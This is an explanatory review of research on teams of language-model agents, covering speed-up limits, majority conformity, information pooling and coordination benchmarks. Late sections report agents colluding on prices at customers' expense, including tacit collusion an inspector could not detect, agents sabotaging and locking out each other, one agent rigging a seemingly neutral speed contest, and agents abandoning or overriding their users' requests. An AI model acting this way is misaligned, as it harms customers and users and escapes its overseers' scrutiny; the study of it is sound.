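If 90% of a ten-hour job can be split among workers, ten workers finish that part in 54 minutes but still need an hour for the rest, so they are 5.3 times as fast as one. A thousand workers finish the divisible part in about half a minute and are 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers can be ten times as fast as one. Even if 99.9% of the work can be split, a thousand workers are only about 500 times as fast as one.

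*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five agents. Each team had to complete 20 small programming tasks. In the most divisible version, 18 of the tasks were independent of each other, and the law limits five agents to 3.6 times the speed of one. In the least divisible version, 16 tasks depended on one another, and the limit is 1.2 times. As the law predicts, teams gained most on divisible work and almost nothing on sequential work, and they generally stayed below the limit.

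Teams were also faster when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance. The median speed-up over all runs was then 1.36, compared with 0.88 when the agents chose for themselves, so a typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. The agents overwrote each other's files, redid finished work and started on functions before the code they depended on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. The one advantage of self-organised teams was that fast agents could take over work from slow ones.

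These teams used models from early 2026 or before, and better software can prevent some of the collisions. For example, Park and colleagues' shared directory doesn't let two agents claim the same slot.

Park and colleagues' results are consistent with Amdahl's law, even though the steps in their tasks also came one after another. The law assumes that everyone already knows what each step is. When nobody does, five agents can search for the next step at once, and whichever finds it can tell the other four.

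### One agent or several for the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested whether a fixed computing budget is better spent on one agent or several. Its expanded version covers 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. The table compares the performance of several agents with that of a single agent on five of the study's six benchmarks.

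| Task | Agents that don't communicate | Best communicating team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Common business tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third its operations data, while a coordinator combines the results. Planning in Minecraft is hard to divide because the steps are few and closely linked. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into place and crafts the wall. A team of three assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all of them could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful. Their messages also used up a budget that they needed for planning.

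The average across all six benchmarks was a 0.3% loss, which mostly shows that the choice of tasks determines the result. In all five rows, the best communicating team did better than the agents that didn't communicate, which had the 70% loss. However, those agents are a weaker control than Park and colleagues' because the software joined all their outputs together instead of picking the best one. On the sixth benchmark, command-line tasks, the non-communicating agents gained 2%, while a team with a coordinator lost 19%.

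Kim and colleagues also found that additional agents were unlikely to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of cases on two benchmarks, but calls it a practical rule and not a universal principle. Park and colleagues' results fit the rule, since single-agent success rates were far below the threshold on the games and slightly above it on Terminal-Bench. Better models may still need teams, because people will also give them harder tasks.

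Teams of more recent models aren't always worth the cost either. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents and teams at building software, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and their scores differed significantly from a single agent's in only one of the four comparisons. Letting one agent think for longer was an alternative worth considering.

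### Tasks that reward exchange, for agents and for people

Exchanging findings helps most on long searches where agents can measure their progress, have the resources to explore, and keep trying different things. One example is searching for a better packing program. On work that divides neatly, such as financial research, most of the gain comes from dividing it, and communication adds a bit more. Short sequential jobs are better left to one agent.

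Amdahl's law is arithmetic, so it applies to people as much as to agents. Coordination can also slow human teams. Mieczkowski and colleagues quote Frederick Brooks, who wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. If everyone talks to everyone, five workers form ten pairs and a thousand form 499,500. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar pattern in agents that build web applications. Tokens per agent fell until a team had about eight members, then rose.

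The concept behind Zou's finding about recognising correct reasoning comes from research on human groups. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) also borrowed from the study of human organisations in *The New Science of Managing Agents*. On 23 hard mathematics problems, independent agents solved 35% and a team of four solved 57%. A system that first explored alternatives and then had a team check each promising answer solved 78%. In another test, they organised the same ten agents as either one group or separate teams, and choosing the better structure for the task improved results by up to 13 percentage points.

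The costs and benefits in these laws can still be very different for agents. Lattimer and colleagues point out that several agents running on one model often make the same mistakes, so their opinions are less independent than those of several people. But a manager can copy an agent halfway through a task or return it to an earlier state. None of these experiments gave the same task to a human team, so we can't tell from them which kind of team gains more from talking.

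Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work. Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, blames a lack of social intelligence rather than a lack of coding skill. In Park and colleagues' experiments, people had helped the successful teams coordinate by writing rules for claiming different approaches and for when to adopt another agent's approach.

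Communication can still take up a large share of agents' time on a job, because although they write messages much faster than people do, they also write code much faster. Anthropic notes that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it, whereas people may spend a long time in meetings before they start on the work.

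## Agreement in crowds of identical agents

The agents in the previous section's experiments had something useful to tell each other, such as a faster way to pack shapes. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), the agents only had to pick one of two letters, and they saw only which letter the others had picked. With the best models, groups of up to a thousand still reached agreement. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Both titles compare the agents with people, but the results about the agents are much more solid than the comparison.

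### Choosing between k and z

All agents in a group run on the same model. Half start out supporting the letter k and half the letter z. On each turn, the software picks one agent at random and gives it a list of all the others and the letter each one supports. The others are listed under random names such as "X7v". The prompt calls the others the agent's friends and asks which letter it wants to support. It doesn't ask the agent to agree with anyone, and there is no reward for doing so. The agent remembers nothing from earlier turns and doesn't see its own current letter. In one round, each agent gets one turn on average.

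De Marzo and colleagues used letters as labels because models strongly prefer some words, such as "yes" over "no". They also swapped the two labels at random during the experiment to cancel out any weaker preference for one letter.

With 50 agents, groups running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement within ten rounds in all 20 runs, while groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

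### The pull towards the majority

Let $m$ be the lead of the first letter, as a fraction of the group:

$$m = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N}$$

Here $N_+$ agents support the first letter, $N_-$ support the second, and $N$ is the size of the group. If 50 agents are split 30 to 20, $m$ is 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent picks the first letter at each value of $m$, and found that for nine of the ten models the results roughly follow

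$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers call $\beta$ the *majority force*, and it differs between models. At $\beta = 0$ an agent chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always joins the majority. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities.

A small lead grows only if $\beta$ is greater than 1. In the group split 30 to 20, 60% of the agents support the leading letter. With $\beta = 1$, the next agent picks that letter just under 60% of the time, so the lead tends to shrink. With $\beta = 3$, the agent picks it 77% of the time, and the lead grows.

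Complete agreement takes a stronger pull. Even when everyone else supports the same letter, an agent picks the other one with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents therefore has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time, and it is likely to agree completely only if this number is below one:

$$\beta > \frac{1}{2}\ln N$$

De Marzo and colleagues get the same threshold from a longer calculation of how much $m$ fluctuates. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. With $\beta = 2$, a group of 1,000 would settle at about 98% agreement, leaving about 20 dissenters.

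### Why physicists recognise the formula

The atoms in a piece of iron behave like tiny magnets. In the Curie-Weiss model, the simplest model of magnetism, each atom points either up or down and tends to line up with the average of the others, while heat flips them at random. The whole piece becomes a magnet only below a certain temperature, because above it heat keeps the directions mixed. An atom's chance of pointing up follows the same formula as an agent's choice, with $\beta$ measuring how cold the iron is.

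This let De Marzo and colleagues use existing results from physics, such as how long a group takes to agree. It is weak evidence about how a language model makes its choice, because anything that follows an average with some random error will behave in much the same way.

### The critical size

In most of the models, $\beta$ fell as the group grew, whereas in a magnet it doesn't depend on the number of atoms. The value of $\beta$ needed for agreement rose with group size. The *critical size* is the group size at which the two values are equal. The time to agree grows slowly with the number of agents below this size and exponentially above it, so in practice groups above the critical size never agree.

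| Model | Critical size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000 |

In one simulation, De Marzo and colleagues started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and split any group that hadn't agreed after ten rounds into its two camps. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and one group of 25 agreed quickly. The evidence for the largest groups is weaker. The time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents needed to agree comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups large enough to find its limit.

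The critical size rises roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Five other measures of ability show the same pattern, so it is hard to tell which ability matters, if any single one does. Differences in counting ability apparently don't explain the pattern. When De Marzo and colleagues asked for the more frequent letter in a list of 501 letters split almost evenly between two, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't follow the majority in the group experiment. The majority force therefore seems to measure a model's inclination to follow the majority at least as much as its ability to identify it.

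The weakening in large groups may also be specific to older models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that used meaningful options instead of letters, tested three newer models in groups of up to 500. The majority force stayed about the same or rose as the groups grew.

### Where the human figure comes from

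No people took part in the experiment. The human figure is *Dunbar's number*, usually given as about 150. Robin Dunbar derived it from data on other primates in his 1993 paper *Coevolution of neocortical size, group size and language in humans*. Primate species with a relatively large neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. Extending this trend to the human brain gives a group size of about 148, with a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 231. De Marzo and colleagues use 200 as the human value in their comparison.

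*Why Humans Aren’t Just Great Apes* lists human groups of about the predicted size, including Neolithic villages of 150 to 200 people and Roman army units of 120 to 130. It presents them as examples that fit the prediction, so they don't show how many groups are much larger or smaller.

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with more data. One statistical method gave estimates between 69 and 109 people, and another between 16 and 42. The confidence intervals, 4 to 520 and 2 to 336, were too wide to support any particular number. Lindenfors and colleagues also point out that the calculation estimates an average group size, although people quote the result as a maximum.

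Dunbar objected to his critics' statistics. They replied in *Why we dispute Dunbar's number*, published in The Conversation, that his preferred method would give about 290 instead of 150. The dispute continues, and *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On* defends the number against attempts to deconstruct it.

Dunbar's number would be a poor comparison even if it were undisputed, because it measures how many relationships a person can keep up, and the agents had none. A closer comparison would be 1,000 people in a hall with a running tally of k and z on a screen. If asked to agree, they would probably do so within a minute or so by switching to whichever letter was ahead. Without that request, many would see no reason to switch, and it would be odd to call that a failure to coordinate.

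The University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* concludes from these figures that language models are better than people at reaching a shared solution, which goes well beyond the evidence. The agents have an advantage in capacity because each can read a list of 999 choices at every turn, but the tally on the screen would give people most of the same benefit. De Marzo himself is more careful, telling PsyPost in Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026) that following the majority is only a basic ingredient of coordination and is not evidence that agents can divide up work or understand what others intend. He also expects that goals or rewards would make agreement easier.

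### Agreement with a reward

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) rewarded agents for agreeing in the *naming game*, which researchers had already played with people. The software pairs agents at random, and each picks a letter from the same list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. The agents remember their last five games but don't know that they belong to a larger group, so none of them is trying to create a common convention.

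Groups of 24 agents arrived at a shared convention without a leader. With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round; Llama 2 took longer. People in the earlier experiments had also formed conventions this way.

Groups of 200 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds as smaller groups. An agent in the naming game has to consider only its last five games, whatever the group's size, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' agents had to read a list that grew with the group. A critical size of 30 or 80 therefore applies to a model in one experiment and isn't a general limit on how many of its copies can agree.

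### Biases that only appear in a group

If the letters are equally good, each should win about equally often. But some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference when choosing their first letter.

Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens using Llama 3.1 agents and two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first moves, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. After a match they nearly always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. By the third game they chose M 56.3% of the time, because they reacted differently to two mismatches in a row depending on which letter they had played first. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Agents therefore met M more often in later games, which made them more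 likely to keep it.

Testing the model's first move can't reveal this bias, but the bias is still a property of the individual model. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) gave single models every possible memory of past games and recorded how likely they were to choose each word. Simulations based on these probabilities closely matched the behavior of real groups of agents, so developers can find such biases without running a whole group, at least in a game this simple.

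Flint and colleagues tested pairs of words where a bias could matter. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his", although the individual models had almost the same initial preferences. Interaction can also reverse a preference. Llama on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more Llama agents tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups made more predictable choices. Above a certain size, which ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, every group that agreed chose the same word.

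### How a minority overturns a convention

Once a group had a convention, Ashery and colleagues added *committed* agents that always used the other letter. If there were enough of them, the whole group switched. In similar experiments with people, committed members had to make up about 25% of the group for it to switch.

Among agents, the committed share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. The 2% figure, about one agent, comes from Llama 3 in groups of 48. Groups running on Llama 3.1 gave up their less favoured letter without any committed agents. A convention among agents can therefore be much easier or much harder to overturn than one among people, and someone who has only seen the group agree can't tell which.

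In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues' follow-up, some groups kept the new opinion even after the researchers removed the committed agents that had introduced it.

### Agreement on a good answer

The computer scientist Philip Feldman objects that quick agreement among copies need not be agreement on a good answer. The experiment with k and z can't say anything about this, because neither letter is better. The follow-up can say more. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues gave nine models 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels, and added the model's own preference $h$ to the formula:

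$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m + h)] + 1\right\}$$

A preference of $h = 0.4$ makes an agent facing an even split behave as if its favourite already led 70 to 30.

Suppose $\beta$ is 3. In an evenly split group, such an agent picks its favourite 92% of the time. But if the whole group starts out supporting the other option, the agent picks its favourite only about 3% of the time, and the group stays at around 95% support for the option its members like less. A group with $\beta = 1$ couldn't get stuck like this, so the strong pull that lets a large group agree can also hold it to a bad choice.

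By this calculation, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested the prediction by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side, and the results matched it well. An evenly split group normally moves towards the opinion its members prefer, so a group usually gets stuck only if most of its agents start on the other side. The preferred opinion may itself be wrong.

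In a related study that Dolan also describes, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia tested models on questions with a right answer. Models that made no mistakes when comparing the lengths of lines on their own began to choose the wrong line when told that a group had chosen it. They gave in more often when the group was described as scientists or judges than when it was described as children.

The evidence so far supports Feldman. A thousand copies that agree after reading each other's answers may provide little more evidence than the first few that answered. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found that most pairs of models lean the same way on the same topics, so using different models would help only partly. None of these experiments gave a group a question with a right answer and compared its answer after discussion with a vote taken before the agents saw each other's choices. That comparison would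 show more directly whether the discussion improved the answer or only made it unanimous.

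## How teams of identical agents fail

Agents read and write far faster than people, but a team of them can still miss the right answer because no agent mentions the fact that matters. Anthropic looked for such failures in the same August 2026 experiments that included its team of flaw-hunting agents. Most teams were copies of one model from the company's Sonnet, Opus or Mythos lines, in increasing order of power. Some failures also occur in human groups, while others happened because the agents were so alike.

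### Four agents with part of the evidence each

In a *hidden profile*, the group's members together have enough evidence to find the best option, but the evidence they all share favours a worse one. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives a small example in which three people choose between A and B, and all the facts are equally important.

| Who knows the facts | Facts for A | Facts for B |
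|---|---|---|
| All three members | 1 | 4 |
| Only member X | 2 | 0 |
| Only member Y | 2 | 0 |
| Only member Z | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 4 |

Each member knows three facts for A and four for B, so they all start out preferring B. If they told each other everything, they would all prefer A.

Ordinary discussion often doesn't get that far, because a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all three members comes up 66% of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. On average, the group hears 2.6 of the four facts for B and only 2.5 of the seven for A, so the discussion seems to confirm that B is better. Stasser and Titus think people also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, which would tilt the discussion further toward B.

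Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions of this kind about hiring, investments and buying property. In each of 400 runs per model, the agents discussed two options and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time. If four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so most of these other models did little or no better than guessing.

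Each agent could have written out everything it knew in seconds, and the others could have read it even faster, so more bandwidth wouldn't have helped.

### People on the same kind of task

Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student body president. When every student had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate, but only 18% did when the researchers divided the information among the members. In one version, where most students initially preferred a weaker candidate, discussion raised that candidate's support from 61% to 75%. The researchers had even warned the students that others might have information they lacked.

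Many later studies found the same problem. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod in which groups talked much more about what everyone knew than about what only one member knew. Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) report in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* that this analysis of 65 studies found groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision. But in their own experiment, 23 of 44 groups of strangers succeeded. Success depends heavily on the task, so Mythos 5's 85% doesn't show that its groups are better than people at pooling information.

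In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave people and GPT-4.1 agents the same three tasks. In one, a group of four must choose where to evacuate. Everyone knows that West City has hotels ready and lies across a bridge, East Town has shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One member also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has blocked the truck. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice. The facts about the river and the dam are much more alarming together than apart, so a member can easily think its own fact isn't worth mentioning.

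The table shows how often members chose correctly.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The agents were better than people at using a full set of facts but worse at putting one together through discussion, which closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for the agents. GPT-4.1 is an old model, though, and some models of its time did better. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents scored 89%, apparently on the same three tasks. On the full set of 65 tasks, they scored 55%, and groups from 15 models averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts.

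### Making agents say what they know

Li and colleagues also tested whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them. On 18 of the tasks, they made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could therefore use the facts well once they had them.

Asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything got them to only 47% accuracy on the three original tasks. More rounds of discussion helped at first, but accuracy was lower after 20 rounds than after 15. A short, two-round procedure worked much better. In each round, every agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each agent summarised the strongest evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80% on the 18 tasks, although nobody told the agents that they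 had different information.

The same procedure might help people less, because they also find it hard to ignore repetition. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018), individual volunteers listened to descriptions of four people applying to share a flat. One applicant had six good points and two bad ones, and another had three of each. When the recording repeated the weaker applicant's good points and the stronger one's bad points, listeners rated the two about equally. Warning them to disregard repetitions didn't help. Most groups keep repeating what everyone already knows, so even a member who has heard every fact may weigh the facts badly.

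Pooling information was harder in larger groups. In Li and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4.1, discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The tasks differed between group sizes, so the trend is only approximate. The calculation above suggests one reason: each extra member makes it more likely that someone will mention a fact everyone knows, but doesn't raise the chance that someone will mention a fact only one member knows.

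### The same idea at the same time

Hidden profiles are difficult because the members know different things, but copies of one model can also fail because they think alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Agents also made similar choices in other experiments. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Another team had instructions to work together, with each agent making something impressive. More than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have warned each other.

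Identical agents can fail when they all choose the same strategy. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no way to coordinate outside it. The agents soon set up background programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Frequent requests might help a single agent get its job through, but when every agent sends them, none gains an advantage and the queue clogs up.

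Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a puzzle with a similar structure. A trillionaire writes to 20 people, who can't contact each other, and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends him a telegram. If more than one person replies, nobody gets anything. If all 20 reason in the same way and act on the result, either everyone replies or nobody does, and the money is lost in both cases. Hofstadter's solution is for each to roll a 20-sided die and reply only if one particular number comes up. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is then

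$$20 \times \frac{1}{20} \times \left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{19} \approx 38\%$$

Identical agents could share a queue on the same principle, by each waiting a random time before asking again. They could also use a central record, like the database that assigned each task in the large Fermat run to only one agent. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

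Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside a laboratory, because they will have different histories and run on different models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation, although it didn't run the experiments with people.

### Why identical reasoners didn't cooperate

One might hope that being alike would at least help agents trust each other. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the choices lead to these results:

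| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $3 each | You get $0, the other gets $5 |
| You defect | You get $5, the other gets $0 | $1 each |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Hofstadter argued that perfectly rational players should cooperate anyway. If there is a rational answer, they will all reach it, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 correctly will both get 39. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and they do better if everyone cooperates. He called players who reason this way, and who rely on the others to do so too, *superrational*.

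When Anthropic had copies of a model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other, the copies all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

Hofstadter was right that similar reasoners would choose alike, but they won't necessarily cooperate. Each player also has to take the similarity into account. An agent that treats the others' choices as fixed will decide to defect, and so will all its copies. Most of the 20 friends whom Hofstadter invited to play a single round against each other reasoned this way too. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all 20 had cooperated, they would have earned $57 each.

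Anthropic's game also differed from Hofstadter's, which had a single round and no contact between players. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, because a player can punish a defector in the next round. But it also lets a player cooperate for a while and then defect just before the others do. An agent that plans to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth expects to earn $32 instead of $30, but if its partner is a copy with the same plan, each gets $28. If both defect from the third round onwards, each gets only $14. Anthropic reports that the agents defected together but not how they reasoned, so this explanation is only a guess.

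### Sellers that settle on a price

In another of Anthropic's experiments, the agents cooperated almost immediately, at their customers' expense. Three to eight agents sold goods in a *Bertrand game*, in which sellers compete on price. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

Economists expect competition to drive the price down to cost in a simple version of this game. Suppose four sellers buy at 10, sell at 15 and share 100 customers equally. Each makes a profit of 125. If one cuts its price to 14.99 and attracts all the customers, it makes 499. The others then have to undercut it, and this continues until hardly any profit is left. Undercutting is much like defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

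When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct way to communicate, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

It's unclear why the agents cooperated here but not in the prisoner's dilemma. They could all see a price cut and match it, which may have helped, or the models may have been trained on a lot of business advice against price wars. Either way, good coordination among agents isn't always good for people. An inspector could have read the messages in the private channel, but would have found only identical prices in the other version, which had no messages.

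### Up to 80 agents build a game

An agent hunting for flaws can miss one without undermining the other agents' work, but programmers building one product depend on each other. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository.

All the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuitable for people, and players would have struggled to understand the interfaces or learn the rules. Anthropic tried telling the agents which teams to form and appointing one as chief executive, but neither made much difference.

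The five models worked together in very different ways, however. Anthropic counted how many *pull requests*, which are proposals to add a change to the shared code, the agents actually merged. It also measured how much they worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a fraction $s_f$ of file $f$, its code-sharing score is

$$\frac{\sum_f s_f(1-s_f)}{\sum_f s_f}$$

An agent that works only on its own files scores 0. An agent that writes all of one file and a quarter of another scores 0.15, and one that makes only small contributions to other agents' files scores close to 1.

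Agents in teams of the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but often made incompatible changes and then abandoned them. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and both teams closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, merged a high proportion of its pull requests while its agents also shared a fair amount of work.

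Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview as hardly working together. That seems a little harsh, because giving each programmer separate files is a sensible way to avoid conflicts, and human managers do it too. Neither measure shows whether the parts fit together. No program can check whether a game is fun, but Lean checked every proof the Fermat teams wrote, so they could build on each other's proofs.

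### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) studies the same problem with only two agents and a clear test of success. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two new features to an existing open-source program. The features are compatible, but they usually affect the same code. Each agent adds one feature, sees only the instructions for it and works on its own copy of the program. The agents can message each other at any time. At the end, the researchers merge the two sets of changes and test both features.

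The models tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and two Qwen3 models with 30 billion weights, one specialised in programming. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. These are all 2025 models, older than any in Anthropic's game experiment, so the 25% rate is weak evidence of what current models can do.

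Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps, yet pairs that could communicate did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. With most of the models, communication did reduce conflicts when the researchers merged the code. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. But the agents tended to agree on which lines each would edit without discussing what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines correctly but failed because they had never discussed the values their code should use.

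Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures to find their causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and the rest were communication failures such as unanswered questions. Stanford HAI quotes an exchange in which one agent warns that a planned addition will cause a conflict. The other replies that it will add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and then does so.

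The researchers suspect that training contributes to this. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't verify, but an agent that can't see its partner's files has to take the partner's word for what they contain. Successful pairs got around the problem by making specific commitments, such as naming the exact lines each agent would change.

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent added a feature that also had to work, some of this decline would happen even without any trouble between the agents. If every feature had the same independent chance of success, the result for pairs would imply 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual results are well below that, so larger teams seem to have had more trouble coordinating.

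CooperBench didn't test pairs of people either. Khatua and colleagues say that adding people to a team typically makes it more productive, but two programmers who couldn't see each other's code would also be at a disadvantage. The tasks were also small enough for one agent, so splitting them brought little benefit to offset the extra work of coordinating.

### When users want different things

The software-building agents described so far were working toward the same product, but Anthropic also gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language and started with no information about the others. Anthropic observed them over four hours, in 120 runs per model.

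With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout.

A truce between agents may still leave their users dissatisfied. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language made the program fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' requests. In many other runs with a truce, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide, which seems better.

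More ordinary conflicts of interest also cause problems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who shared something through their agents, such as a computing budget or a group food order. They tested recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings, and in all four the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled as the team grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

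The best remedy also varied by task. A designated leader and clear priorities improved the results when agents shared a budget, but appointing a chief executive hardly helped the teams that built games. For food orders, requiring agents to read their messages before ordering helped.

### Do smarter models coordinate better?

Anthropic concludes that "coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence", nor from making individual agents well behaved. Its own results look more encouraging, because newer or more powerful models did better on several of its tests.

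| Test | Weaker results | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling scattered facts | 17–36% (other models) | About 85% (Mythos 5) |
| Choosing well when one source lies a lot | 62% (Sonnet models) | About 85% (Mythos 5) |
| Merging code in teams of 80 | Few pull requests closed (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6) | Most pull requests merged (newer models) |
| Conflicting instructions | Mostly force or no settlement (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6) | 98% truce (Mythos 5) |

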